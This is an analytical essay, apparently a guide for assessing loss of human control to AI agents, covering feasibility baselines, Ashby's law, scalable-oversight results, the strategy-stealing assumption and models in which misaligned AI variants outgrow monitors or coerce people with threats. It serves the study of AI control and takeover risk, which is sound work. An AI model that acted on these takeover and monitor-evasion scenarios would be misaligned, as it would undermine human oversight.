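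An assessor who finds only voluntary handovers should therefore also ask about the total. Did some body have authority over all the parties that handed over power? Did it know how much power AI agents held altogether, and did it set a limit, or decide against one, while it could still have enforced it? Can it reverse its decision? A parliament that votes down a limit after an informed debate has made a decision about the total. If it never took up the matter, treating its silence as agreement would repeat the mistake about Hume's sleeping passenger. Power that passes the six questions case by case, but that no such body ever considered as a whole, still belongs in a rather than r, since no AI system went rogue to get it. The report should list it separately, as power that AI agents hold through individual appointments without a collective decision. Between rival states there is often no body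 that could have decided, and the assessor then has to find out whether they could realistically have created one.

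## Checking whether full human control was feasible

Suppose two rival states each put AI agents in charge of air defence because the other is doing the same. Both governments know the risks, set limits and sign the order. If they could have agreed on and enforced a treaty, they chose to hand over control, however unwise that was. If no such treaty was possible and human commanders would have been too slow to stop an attack, they had no real alternative.

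An assessor has to estimate how much control people could have kept. The estimate shows whether an appointment was a free choice, because people who could not have kept control did not choose to give it up. It is also the baseline for measuring any shortfall in control. Without that baseline, an assessor might blame people for losing control that nobody could have kept, or praise them for keeping a little when they could have kept a lot.

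Approval does not show that people had a choice. Hume's passenger, who was carried aboard a ship asleep, might wake and enjoy the voyage but still have no way off. A population that is happy with its AI administrators may likewise have no feasible alternative to them, so the assessor should record approval separately from whether full human control was feasible.

Feasibility also depends on when it is assessed. A ministry may be able to take its work back from AI agents in the first year but not in the tenth, after its experienced staff have retired. If officials could have foreseen this, the assessor should judge feasibility as of the first year. Otherwise people could excuse a handover by pointing out that no alternatives remain, even though the handover itself removed them.

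### Three baselines

An assessor can compare the control people have now with the control they had before the AI systems arrived, the most they could have kept while using the systems, or the control they would have had if they had not built the systems. The assessor can reach three different conclusions from the same facts, depending on the comparison.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, AI agents run a country's electricity grid. An assessor lists 100 goals that the energy ministry might reasonably set, such as keeping hospitals supplied through a storm, and counts those the ministry would have at least a 95% chance of achieving. This applies the definition of control that Chin and colleagues use, with a threshold added. The count is 60 today, the same as ten years ago, before the agents were installed. It would now be 75 if the ministry had kept trained engineers and a working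 override. It would be only 45 if the ministry had never installed the agents, because rooftop solar panels and electric cars have made the grid much harder to run by hand.

| Baseline | Goals within reach | Today's 60 by comparison | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI agents | 60 | the same | no change |
| Best use of the AI agents | 75 | 15 fewer | loss |
| No AI agents | 45 | 15 more | gain |

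The public can use the comparison with the past to see whether the ministry can do less than it used to, and the ministry can use the comparison with no agents to judge whether installing them was a good idea. Only the comparison with best use shows that the ministry has lost a fifth of the control it could have had.

The feasible baseline is the highest figure among the options people really had, which here is 75. For a more dangerous technology, the highest figure might come from not building it. If people could reach 30 goals with the best-managed use of the technology and 45 without building it, the feasible baseline would be 45, provided that they could have chosen not to build it.

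An assessor can take the figure for the past from records, although some of the change since then will have nothing to do with AI. The other two figures have to be estimated because they describe things that never happened. The assessor can improve these estimates by studying similar organisations that kept more staff or adopted the agents later, and should report a range. If the ministry could have kept between 60 and 80 goals, its shortfall is between 0 and 20.

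"Not building" also needs a definition, since people can refrain from building one kind of AI and still build others. Carlsmith says that people avoid the alignment problem if they build no superintelligent AI agents, meaning agents vastly better than any human expert at almost every intellectual task, and that they handle it if they build such agents but can use them safely only for limited tasks, such as mathematical research, or under heavy restrictions. People who avoid the problem might still get most of the benefits from narrower systems, from AI that isn't an agent, or from systems only somewhat better than people. Handling the problem involves using superintelligent agents, so it belongs under the second baseline.

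People might be able to refrain from building superintelligence for a while, but not forever. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, thinks people can slow superintelligence down but not prevent it, and proposes delaying it to 2040. If the group is right, an assessor should compare a world that built superintelligence early with one that built it later and had more time to prepare. A comparison with a world that never built it would set the baseline too high. Delay would also postpone any help from superintelligent systems, which Carlsmith thinks could, if well directed, help people make the next ones safe.

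### The law of requisite variety

Full human control may be impossible for reasons unrelated to anyone's choices. The simplest is the law of requisite variety, formulated by W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things). The law limits how much anyone can control with too few responses.

Suppose that a grid's operators face 64 kinds of fault and have 8 emergency procedures. Suppose also that any two faults that meet the same procedure lead to different outcomes. The operators assign one procedure to each fault. Since 64 ÷ 8 = 8, at least one procedure must cover 8 or more faults, and those faults lead to at least 8 different outcomes. No cleverer assignment can avoid this. In general, if D is the number of kinds of disturbance, R the number of kinds of response and E the number of kinds of outcome,

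E ≥ D ÷ R

Taking logarithms to base 2 turns the division into subtraction, and the example becomes 6 − 3 = 3 bits. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a reference page on cybernetics, also subtracts a term K for buffering, which is protection that works without anyone responding. If spare power lines halve the number of kinds of fault that matter, K is 1 bit, and the minimum falls to 2 bits, or 4 kinds of outcome.

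Whether 8 outcomes are too many depends on which of them the ministry would accept. If it would accept only one, the operators can't produce that outcome after every fault. The law implies no problem if any of the 8 would do. The law also sets only a lower limit, so operators with many procedures can still do badly if they have the wrong ones.

The result assumes that different faults met with the same procedure lead to different outcomes. If many of them end in the same harmless flicker, 8 procedures may be enough. It also assumes that the operators can tell which fault has occurred and respond before the outcome is settled. D depends on how finely the assessor sorts the faults, and someone who treats every broken cable as its own kind will get a much larger D. The law can therefore show how a mismatch arises, but it can't provide a measure of humanity's control that is independent of how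 the faults are sorted.

AI can affect both sides of the inequality. If attackers use AI tools to increase the kinds of fault to 1,024 and the operators still have 8 procedures, the minimum rises to 128 kinds of outcome. An AI system with 1,024 suitable responses could lower the minimum to 1, but the operators would then depend on that system.

Dependence of this kind need not reduce their control. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, considers a commander who chooses the target and a regulator that must obey. If the regulator is perfect, it achieves whatever target the commander picks despite every disturbance, so the commander has complete control over the outcome. With four targets to choose from, the commander needs only four commands and doesn't need to know 1,024 responses. This control depends on the regulator's obedience, because a regulator with its own aims is another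 source of disturbance, and the people in charge would need enough responses to counter it as well.

### Speed, expert work and competition

Ashby's basic argument assumes that the regulator finishes its work before the environment moves. A mouse that sees the cat coming, for example, can reach its hole before the claws strike. But a thermostat in a water bath gets no warning when someone lowers in a cold flask, so it reacts only once the temperature has begun to drop. Regulation that responds only after errors occur is always imperfect, though it may be good enough if the errors are small and people can correct them.

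Humans could lose control of AI agents that work much faster than they do. *Import AI 435* (Clark, 2025) retells an analogy by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. In it, a company runs 50 times faster than its human chief executive. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, the company does 400 hours of work, or ten working weeks. Its staff mean well, but they cannot wait that long for each answer, so they find ways to decide without the executive.

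Speed therefore changes what kind of supervision is possible. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control, which operates beforehand or in real time, from oversight, which works through policy or after the fact. An executive who is too slow to supervise decisions in real time can still set budgets in advance and read the accounts afterwards. That may be enough for a furniture company, but reviewing a missile launch afterwards is too late to prevent the harm.

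People also have to judge work they could not have done themselves. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* quotes researcher Ajeya Cotra's analogy of an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company, has no adult allies and must hire someone to run it. Interviews, references and trial periods don't help the child much, because a dishonest candidate can do as well in them as an honest one.

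Even when people are able to check the work, there may be too few of them to check all of it. If AI agents make 10,000 decisions a day and a reviewer needs six minutes for each, full review takes 1,000 hours, or 125 people working eight-hour days. Reviewing a random 1% takes only ten hours. That sample will reveal common errors, but it has only a 1% chance of including a single disastrous decision made that day. Full review is more feasible when checking the work is much easier than doing it. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof line by line even if no person could have found it, but no such procedure exists for a corporate strategy or a peace plan.

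Even when control is technically possible, competition can put developers who maintain it at too great a disadvantage, as with the two firms in the earlier payoff table. Carlsmith distinguishes two standards for how competitive safe development must be. Fully competitive safety means a developer can build ever more capable AI safely while keeping pace with even extremely incautious rivals, so caution brings almost no disadvantage. Adequately competitive safety means only that the disadvantage is small enough, given the developer's actual rivals, to prevent loss of control.

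A feasibility test should use the weaker standard. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival and needs four months for safety checks. The checks use up most of its lead, but the developer can complete them and stay ahead. With a two-month lead, it could not do so unless the rival also slowed down. Carlsmith points out that nearly every actor has reasons to avoid losing control, so better information about the danger, or shared safety techniques, might persuade a reckless rival to take more care. Developers acting together may therefore have been able to do what one could not do alone, so an assessor should state whose options the baseline describes.

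### The argument that nobody can control superintelligence

Aguirre's *Control Inversion* (2025) gives three arguments that people could not keep meaningful control of superintelligent agents. Aguirre counts control as meaningful if people can understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency.

- Control is adversarial. It puts people in conflict with something faster, more strategic and more capable than they are, and they would lose whatever restrictions they started with.
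- Even a perfectly aligned system would differ so much from people in speed, complexity and depth of thought that control would be impossible or meaningless.
- Developers work under competitive and economic pressures that push them to delegate more and to neglect strong controls.

He concedes that people might in theory reach controlled superintelligence by building formally verified systems (ones with mathematically proven properties) and gradually expanding their abilities, but he thinks this would require reversing current priorities almost completely. His claim is therefore about practice, and a feasible baseline could still include such a reversal.

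The first argument is strong only if the system opposes its users. Yampolskiy quotes a reply by the researchers Everitt and Hutter, who agree that a much more intelligent system may be nearly impossible to control if it is trying to escape, but note that its human designers decide its goals. This reply holds only if developers can set those goals reliably, and at present they cannot. They train models by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging other behaviour, and they have no way to confirm what goals result.

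The second argument is more original because it would apply even to a loyal system. Aguirre's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* (2025) compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. The company's bylaws could require it to do what the fern wants, but the two differ so much in speed and range of action that "control" would not apply. Aguirre supports this with Ashby's law, which he takes to mean that a controller needs as many knobs and dials as the controlled system has degrees of freedom.

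Ashby's own treatment of an obedient regulator shows that this claim is too strong. Someone who commands a perfect regulator needs only enough signals to pick a target, so Ashby's law does not rule out human control of a loyal superintelligence, however complex it is inside. Aguirre adds that the claim "approaches a mathematical fact", since anyone who could understand and predict a superintelligence would have to be superintelligent too. But people can predict results without predicting the steps that lead to them. A weak chess player cannot foresee a chess program's moves, but knows the program will win and can turn it off.

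The fern example does help explain goal-setting, because a fern cannot want a merger or notice that it should stop wanting one. People can form goals, but if a system understands the options far better than they do, they will increasingly want whatever it describes favourably. The system would still obey them, but only formally would they be choosing the goal. An assessor can look for this by checking whether people ever choose against the system's advice and whether they understand the options they reject.

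In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) makes the broader claim that no one can fully control advanced AI. He observes that computer scientists usually check whether a problem is solvable before investing in a solution, but no one has published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the AI control problem is solvable. He illustrates the difficulty with a self-driving car whose passenger says "Please stop the car!"

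| Type of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a highway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, perhaps the hard shoulder |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and pulls in at the next rest stop |
| Delegated | Drives to the gym unasked, because exercise would do the passenger good |

Yampolskiy concludes that people can have control or safety but not both. Literal obedience is dangerous because people give foolish and malicious orders, and in the delegated case the AI is in charge. The two middle rows don't fit this conclusion well. In those rows, the passenger gets what they wanted and can give a new order if the car guesses wrong, which is enough for control as Chin and colleagues define it. Yampolskiy's conclusion depends on his view that anything short of 100% safety is insufficient for risks to human survival,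 a standard people have never met with anything they control, including their nuclear weapons.

He also quotes a purported proof that nobody can keep every advanced AI under control. In the proof, someone copies an AI program that engineers have proved safe, removes the copy's safety features and distributes it so widely that no one can recall it. This assumes that someone obtains the program and that nobody stops the distribution. It is a good argument for protecting such programs from theft, but it does not show that protection must fail.

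The lack of a proof that the problem is solvable is also weaker evidence than Yampolskiy suggests. He himself quotes the researcher Paul Christiano's reply that early failures to solve a problem are little evidence of its difficulty unless they produce a proof of impossibility. Some formal work suggests that control may be feasible. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines a property called shutdown instructability and proves that it implies appropriate shutdown behaviour, preserves human autonomy and avoids harm to the user. This gives developers a coherent target, but not a method for training a superintelligent system to have the property.

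### Superior software and AI overseers

AI Impacts, a research group that collects arguments about AI risk, examines the argument that AI systems will become more competent than people, that people will therefore let them make most decisions, and that humans will then lose control of the future. The group replies that people do not generally seem to become disempowered by owning software far superior to them, even when it makes many decisions while carrying out their will. For example, a driver who follows a navigation app lets it choose nearly every turn and still arrives where they wanted to go.

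The navigation app example shows that something can make most of the decisions without being in control. It doesn't settle whether the same is true of AI agents, because the app has no goals beyond the trip, and the driver would notice if it led to the wrong town and could manage with a paper map. The reply weakens as each of these conditions disappears. AI Impacts' *Will malign AI agents control the future?* itself calls the argument suggestive, though invalid as stated.

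The other main reply is that people could use AI to help them supervise powerful AI. A trusted system would check a somewhat more capable one, which would then help check the next. Aguirre thinks this assumes what it needs to show. In his analogy, the fern charms a first-grader, who writes instructions for a second-grader, and so on up to the head of General Motors. Each step may seem to work, but the company does what the fern wants only as far as its executives happen to care about ferns.

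If each of ten links has a 95% chance of holding, independently of the others, the whole chain has only about a 60% chance of holding. Having several overseers at each link would help, provided that they don't share blind spots. Two overseers who each miss 10% of errors would together miss 1% if their mistakes were unrelated, but 10% if they always missed the same errors. Models trained on similar data may well make similar mistakes.

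In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues tried to measure how well a weaker AI system can oversee a stronger one as the gap between them grows. They treated oversight as a contest, studied it in four games, and rated the players with Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system rated 400 points above the overseer, a gap at which the stronger chess player would be expected to score about 91%. The estimate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia (a game of hidden identities), 10.0% for finding malicious code hidden in a program, and 9.4% for a war game. The rates fell further against stronger systems.

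These figures are evidence against assuming that AI overseers will keep up, but they fall far short of showing that control is infeasible. In the games, the overseer faces an opponent that is trying to win, whereas a real system might not be trying to escape, and real overseers could inspect a model's inner workings or withhold access to dangerous equipment. The difference between debate and the other games also suggests that much depends on how people arrange the oversight. The figures come from 2025 models playing games, so applying them to systems far beyond human ability requires extrapolating the trend.

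Assessors have no good reason to treat control of today's AI systems as generally infeasible, because people can usually restrict what a system can access, slow it down or go without it. Control of superintelligent agents looks doubtful under competitive conditions and has not been shown to be feasible even under careful ones. The assessor should therefore give two figures for how much control people could have kept, one assuming developers can make their systems obedient and one assuming they can't. If both figures lead to the same verdict, the assessor doesn't need to settle which assumption is right.

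### Whether humans ever had control

Chin and colleagues report the view, which they attribute to a 2021 work by Lee, that humans never had control and so cannot lose it. On this view, the inquiry starts from a mistake. The idea dates back at least to 1767, when the Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson wrote that nations stumble upon institutions that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". No one planned the Industrial Revolution or decides how much bread a city will eat.

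This is largely true of humanity as a whole, but not of everything people do together. Health workers and governments set out to eradicate smallpox and did it. Ministries, firms and families also reliably achieve many smaller goals. An assessor can test whether people have lost control at those levels, and can ask who handed over control of a budget or an army, even if nobody ever controlled the future as a whole.

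The objection most weakens the comparison with the past. If humanity could reliably achieve only 5 of 100 large goals, such as ending hunger or preventing wars, before AI, then finding that it can achieve 5 now means very little. The comparison with best use still works. If AI could help people cooperate well enough to achieve 30 of those goals, but they end up able to achieve only 5, they have fallen 25 short of what was feasible, even though they have lost nothing they used to have. Whether to call this shortfall a loss of control is mostly a question of wording, but people who learned of it would have good reason to mind.

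People can also lose influence over an economy that nobody controls, because markets respond to what people buy. If households account for 70% of spending and shift a tenth of their purchases to other goods, they redirect 7% of all spending. If AI-run firms traded mainly with one another and the household share fell to 7%, the same shift would redirect only 0.7% of all spending, so people's preferences would have a tenth as much effect on the economy.

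## Checking whether the human share of influence stays stable

Suppose an assessor had watched household spending fall from 70% to 7% of the total. The first two tests would show whether people chose the handover and whether they could have avoided it, but not whether their share of power was still shrinking. People pass the third test if that share does not shrink over time, whatever AI systems do. They could pass it even if hostile AI systems existed, as long as those systems did not gain a larger share.

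### The strategy-stealing assumption

The idea behind the test comes from Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He imagines that unaligned AI, meaning AI with goals people don't share, controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. People might then hope that, on average, at least 99% of the universe's resources will end up serving human ends. This would follow if, for any plan an unaligned AI has for shaping the distant future, humans with equal resources have a plan that wins them about as much flexible influence. Christiano calls this the strategy-stealing assumption.

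Game theorists call an argument "strategy-stealing" when it shows that a player can't be at a disadvantage because the opponent's best strategy is open to both. If an AI system gets rich by trading shares, people can have their own AI systems trade in the same way and put the profits in human accounts.

People don't yet know what they want in the long run, so their influence has to be flexible enough for them to decide later how to use it. An AI system that wants only paperclips can start building paperclip factories today. People who copied everything it did would end up with paperclips too, so they need to copy only the steps that gain resources, such as mining and trading, and keep the proceeds in a form they can redirect.

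People can keep their influence while AI agents do the work. In an example of Carlsmith's, parents hire a guard for their children, and the guard does the work according to the parents' wishes. For this test, an assessor should therefore count power that people have given to AI agents as human if people can take it back, and as AI-held if they cannot. The assessor should also report the human share without any power delegated to AI agents, in case the agents go rogue.

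The assumption concerns only whether a human majority would last once people had one. In a comment on the post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah agreed that humans with 99% of resources, aligned AI and no infighting would probably keep their 99%. He was less sure how the world would reach that position, because he would expect unaligned systems to get most of the resources if people deployed AI without solving alignment.

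### Taylor's symmetry argument

Christiano takes the 99% result from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In a unit-sum game, each player chooses an action, and the rules then divide one unit of resources among the players, with nobody getting less than zero. The division may also depend on something nobody knows in advance, such as which technology will work. The game is symmetric if it doesn't matter who takes which action, so two players who swapped actions would also swap portions.

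Suppose there are 12 players, of whom an AI coalition controls 3 and humans control 9. The argument has four steps.

1. The humans split into three groups of 3, each as large as the AI coalition.
2. Each group independently follows the AI coalition's policy, including any random choices it makes.
3. Four groups of equal size are now following the same policy in a game that treats players alike, so all four expect the same portion.
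4. The portions add up to 1, so each group expects a quarter and the humans together expect three quarters.

In general, if humans control at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1, they can expect at least that share of the resources. For example, if humans control 99 of 100 players, k is 100 and they can expect at least 99% of the resources.

When the groups don't divide evenly, the guarantee drops to the next lower fraction in the series 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. If humans are 67% of the players, they are guaranteed two thirds, but at 66% they are guaranteed only half. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that a better proof could not close this gap, because there are games in which a coalition just short of two thirds can't get more than half.

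A minority has no guaranteed share of resources. Taylor proves this with a game similar to this one. Each player picks a number from 1 to 1,000, and those who picked the most popular number share everything. A majority can secretly agree on a random number. An outsider has one chance in 1,000 of matching it, so the outsiders together expect at most 0.1% of the resources, even if they are 49% of the players. If the human share fell from 60% to 40%, people could lose far more than 20 percentage points, because a hostile majority might be able to exclude them.

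The proof requires the humans to know the AI coalition's policy, and Taylor acknowledges that copying a policy is harder in practice than in the game. What works depends on circumstances, so an AI system might do well by buying land next to its own data centre, but buying that land might not help someone on another continent. People would have to copy the way the AI turns circumstances into a strategy, and Taylor leaves open how anyone could infer that from its behaviour. Christiano answers that people's AI systems needn't watch the other AI, because they can use whatever procedure it used to find its strategy. This works only if people have AI systems that are equally capable and on their side.

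### The arithmetic of drift

Even a small departure from the assumption matters if it persists, because growth compounds. Let H₀ and A₀ be the resources that humans and AI systems hold at the start, and H and A what they hold after t years. Let d be the amount by which the annual growth rate of AI-held resources exceeds that of human-held resources, with both compounding continuously. Then

H/A = (H₀/A₀) × e^(−d × t)

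The ratio of AI-held to human-held resources therefore grows by a factor of e^d each year. If humans start with 99 times as much as AIs, the two hold equal amounts after ln(99)/d years, or about 4.6/d years.

| Growth gap (d) | Years until humans hold 98% | Years until 50% | Years until 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 70 | 460 | 679 |
| 5 percentage points | 14 | 92 | 136 |
| 30 percentage points | 2 | 15 | 23 |

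The human share barely falls at first. With a gap of 5 points, people lose only one percentage point in the first 14 years, but near parity they lose more than one every year. An assessor who waits for a noticeable fall will therefore detect the decline late. The logarithm of H/A falls by d every year from the start, so tracking it gives a much earlier warning, as does comparing the two growth rates directly.

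These figures are not forecasts, since a gap is unlikely to stay constant for a century. The formula also leaves out transfers. Theft and irrevocable gifts can suddenly move resources to AI systems, and taxes can move them back.

### Consumption and selection

Human holdings could grow more slowly than those of AI systems simply because people spend part of their returns, even if they invest equally well. Suppose both earn 8% a year. Humans spend 5 points of this on food, homes, medicine and holidays and reinvest the other 3, while AI systems reinvest everything. Then d is 5 points, and parity comes after 92 years.

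Christiano considers a related case in which the AI puts all its resources into influencing the future and humans put in only a tenth of theirs. The AI then puts in 1% of total resources and humans put in 9.9%, so the AI ends up with roughly 10% of the influence instead of 1%. He thinks this gives the AI a one-time advantage but doesn't change the dynamics afterwards.

Whether the advantage comes only once depends on how people save. If they put 9.9 into a fund and reinvest everything it earns, the ratio stays at 9.9 to 1. If they instead keep spending 5 percentage points of their return every year, the ratio falls to 9.9 to 1 after 46 years and continues to fall. An assessor should therefore find out whether people have set aside any resources that nobody may consume.

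Christiano suggests that a majority could also recover the loss by taxing savers. In the example with an 8% return, a tax of just under 5% a year on AI-held wealth, paid out to people, would keep the ratio at 99 to 1. People would need to introduce the tax early. Mohseni (2026, *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*) points out that a party whose power is rising can't credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger. Agreements about future shares are therefore most likely to hold if people make them, and set up ways to enforce them, while AI systems still have something to lose by refusing.

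A gap can also open because some AI systems spread faster than others. In one of Mohseni's models, AI variants multiply in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned variant leaves a share x of resources to humans, and a misaligned one leaves nothing. Monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability q and take away a fraction σ of its resources. Misaligned variants spread if σ × q is less than x.

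Suppose aligned variants leave humans 10%, and monitors catch half of the misaligned ones. A 15% penalty is too weak, because misaligned variants gain 10% by misbehaving and lose only 7.5% on average. A 30% penalty raises the average loss to 15%, so misaligned variants die out when they are rare. But if the monitors are drawn from the AI population, they catch fewer offenders as misaligned variants spread. With the 30% penalty, misaligned variants then take over once they exceed a third of the population.

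Lo and Zhao (2026) reach a similar conclusion through a different argument in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. In their model, an AI system that spends resources on people reproduces more slowly, but people can make up for this by restoring helpful systems first after a failure that hits many systems at once. Finding out which systems were helpful takes effort, and because everyone shares the benefit, people are tempted to leave the checking to others. If they do, helpful systems lose their advantage.

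Both models treat AI systems somewhat like organisms. Developers currently decide which systems to copy and which to retire, and Mohseni counts such decisions as a sanction. The models' results will matter more if AI systems come to control their own copying, or if developers retire systems for being unprofitable rather than misaligned.

### Strategies that people cannot copy

Christiano lists eleven ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail. In a comment on the post, Lukas Finnveden sorts most of them into three groups: some goals make it easier to gather influence, the real world has no fixed total to divide, and people care about things other than influence.

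Goals that are easy to check have an advantage because it is easier to build AI that pursues them. A developer can measure whether an AI system made money more easily than whether it served its users' long-term interests. If developers could build capable AI only for measurable goals, people with other goals would have no comparable AI to use. Christiano considers this the most important failure. He sees a milder version in institutions, since large organisations may be much more effective when they pursue short-term metrics. But he thinks institutions are still weak compared with the people who run and own them.

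Simple goals also make cooperation easier. AI systems with explicit goals could agree on a compromise and act as one, while 99 human groups argue over what to do with the proceeds of a joint venture. Christiano thinks people have reasonable solutions, such as a lottery in which the groups pool their resources and a random draw decides who controls the pool. Each group expects to control as much as before, and the pool is as large as a rival coalition's. But people would have to trust the winner not to mistreat everyone else, which is much easier if they want similar things.

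Some values can be satisfied only if humans stay alive. An AI system that cares only about paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague, and people could not threaten it in the same way because disease would not harm it. But machines have other weak points, such as their power supplies, so people might have the advantage instead.

Persuasion causes a similar problem. If an AI system is set up to do whatever its owner wants, a rival can redirect it by changing what the owner wants. People could protect themselves by talking to others only under tightly controlled conditions, but few would accept that. Some ideas may also be easier to spread than others. In Christiano's example, people might accept a simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, more easily than a subtle set of values, and those who hold the subtle values could not copy that success.

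Threats work because the total isn't fixed. Suppose 99% of agents want one thing and 1% want another, and the 1% threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The majority cannot make the same threat because it has much more to lose. If the threat succeeds, the minority multiplies its share by fifty without growing. Christiano says he has no strong view on how serious this is but could imagine it being a big deal. Finnveden adds that small groups have less reason to spend resources on things that benefit everyone, such as preventing extinction, and can save their resources while larger groups spend theirs.

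Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is a good enough approximation to act on. He adds that a majority doesn't have to copy a minority if it can stop it. For instance, a government doesn't need its own bioweapon if it can arrest the person who has one. This is a better defence than copying, but it requires people to notice the threat in time and agree on a response. It also stops working if people lose their majority, which several of the failures on the list could cause.

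### Human mistakes

The researcher Wei Dai raised a more basic objection in the comments. People make many mistakes that an ideal strategist would not. An AI system that defers to its users will go along with those mistakes, and a rival system with no users to obey will exploit them. Dai compares this to playing chess against a superhuman program. The player can see that the program is getting the better positions, but can only stop it by handing over every move to another program.

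Christiano replied that he had broader instructions in mind than starting a car company. A user would tell the AI to make money and keep the user in control of it, or even to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". An AI system that understood such an instruction could plan as well as its rival while leaving the ultimate goal open.

Dai answered that Christiano seemed to rely on narrow instructions to argue that the AI would be safe and on broad ones to argue that it could compete. Christiano thought the dispute was partly about terms, and said he meant what the user would want after reflection. But the broader the instruction, the harder it is for a user to check whether the AI is carrying it out. In terms of the appointment test, people might be able to keep up with a rival only by giving their AI agents a scope so wide that nobody could tell when the agents exceeded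 it.

Dai also doubted that a one-time advantage matters little. People might, on reflection, wish they had cared more about the far future, and by then they could already have lost much of what they valued.

### Whether good values can compete

Carlsmith asks whether good values could compete even if people solved all these problems and had AI systems that pursued their values as skilfully as any rival. He distinguishes two ways good values might lose.

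In the first case, competition leaves everyone worse off, as with the two automating firms or an arms race, so every party can gain from an enforceable agreement.

In the second, one party has a lasting advantage because of what it values. Carlsmith's extreme case is an agent he calls a locust, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. It might burn up a galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. A paperclip maker wants the galaxy for paperclips, so it would agree with people that neither side should burn it. The locust has no reason to agree, because it wants to burn things. Agents that are willing to lie, or that never stop to reflect, could have similar though smaller advantages.

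An agreement can't remove an advantage of this kind, so people would have to prevent such agents from arising or from growing. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably need some prevention, but he worries that an authority strong enough to suppress every dangerous set of values could become a tyranny or stop all change. He also says much depends on facts nobody knows, including whether warfare in space favours the defender. If it does, people who moved more slowly could at least keep what they had.

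The distinction is also useful on a smaller scale, because an assessor who finds a growth gap needs to know its cause to choose a remedy. If AI-run firms reinvest everything only because their competitors do, they could all accept a common rule, but if growth is their goal, they will resist any rule that slows them down.

### Whether control requires a stable share

In a growing economy, people can be better off with a smaller share of resources. In Mohseni's model, humans hold all resources before AI, and each unit has a productivity of 1. If AI raises that productivity to s, humans need a share of only 1/s to be as well off as before, which is 2% if productivity rises 50-fold.

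The contest over resources need not be zero-sum either, since both sides can gain from trade. Even a hostile AI may have reasons for restraint. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) considers a selfish AI that is much stronger than people. If it plunders without limit, people flee and its future income falls. A sufficiently patient AI therefore has an "encompassing interest" in human affairs and takes only some of what people make.

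This would spare people a catastrophe, but it would not leave them in control, just as serfs were not in control even though their lords benefited from their work. It would also stop protecting people once an AI system had nothing to gain from what they produce.

Mohseni develops this reply. Growth makes people cheap to keep, but gives an AI system that doesn't care about them no reason to keep them. In the model, such a system will leave humans as well off as before only if

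dependence + cost of conflict > 1/s

Dependence is the fraction of its output that the AI would lose without human cooperation, and the cost of conflict is the fraction that people could destroy if negotiations failed. Suppose people need 2% of the output to be as well off as before. If the AI would lose 5% without them, it could accept a deal that gives them 2%, though it may still bargain hard and give them less. If dependence falls to 1% and people can destroy only another 0.5%, the AI would lose at most 1.5% without a deal, so it wouldn't accept one that gives them 2%.

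Mohseni responds similarly to the economic argument from comparative advantage, according to which people can always trade profitably with a partner that is better at everything. That argument shows that human work adds something to AI production, but not that it adds enough for people to live on.

Relative size matters in Lo and Zhao's model because people's influence can disappear even when they keep everything they have. Humans in the model encourage AI systems to be helpful by restoring them after failures, but have limited capacity to do so. If the number of AI systems grows and human capacity doesn't, each system can expect less help from people and so has less to gain by being useful to them.

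Mohseni accepts that an AI system with no use for what humans have could leave them alone, and they would then keep what they had. They would lose some of it if the system outbid them for land and energy. If people also value being able to correct AI systems, being rich is not enough, because they also need an AI that cares about them enough to accept correction.

A stable share is therefore unnecessary for prosperity, and people could control the future with a small share if the AI systems holding the rest were reliably on their side. A large share gives people control that doesn't depend on those systems' goodwill. An assessor who finds the human share falling should report that people are becoming more dependent on AI systems, but should not conclude from this alone that they have lost control. The report should also give the distance to one half, below which the symmetry argument guarantees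 nothing, and to the point at which people's leverage no longer covers the share they need to live as well as before.

### Whether a stable share is enough

The human share of influence can stay constant while its distribution among people changes greatly. Suppose humans hold 99% throughout, but the share held by everyone outside the richest 1% falls from 60% to 6%. The total human share is stable, yet most people have lost nine tenths of their influence. AI can cause this kind of power concentration even while it depends heavily on human inputs.

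Mohseni shows that if several identical groups can supply something AI needs, they undercut each other until each gets only what it would have had if negotiations failed. A group that controls the only source can hold out for more. In a worked example, a small group in this position stays better off than before AI until the AI is nearly independent, even if the AI doesn't care about people at all. The rest of the population needs a well-aligned AI much earlier. Control of chips and data centres may therefore preserve leverage for a small group but not for most humans. An assessor can account for this by applying the test twice, once to all humans and once to everyone outside the group with the largest holdings.

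People may also own resources that they can't direct. Suppose they own 99% of the world's wealth, but 60 percentage points of that are shares in companies whose AI managers they can't replace without ruining the business. They can then redirect only 39% of the world's wealth, even though their ownership share hasn't changed and they may keep receiving dividends for decades. Counting only flexible influence solves this in principle, but the assessor has to examine large holdings one by one and ask what would happen if the owners wanted to use them differently.

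Persuasion is harder to account for. Christiano is particularly concerned that people might give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time, and a count of resources would show this only after it had happened.

A share can also be stable because it has already collapsed. People who held 5% of all power for a century would pass a test based only on the trend. The assessor therefore has to compare the share with the feasible baseline as well as check whether it is falling.

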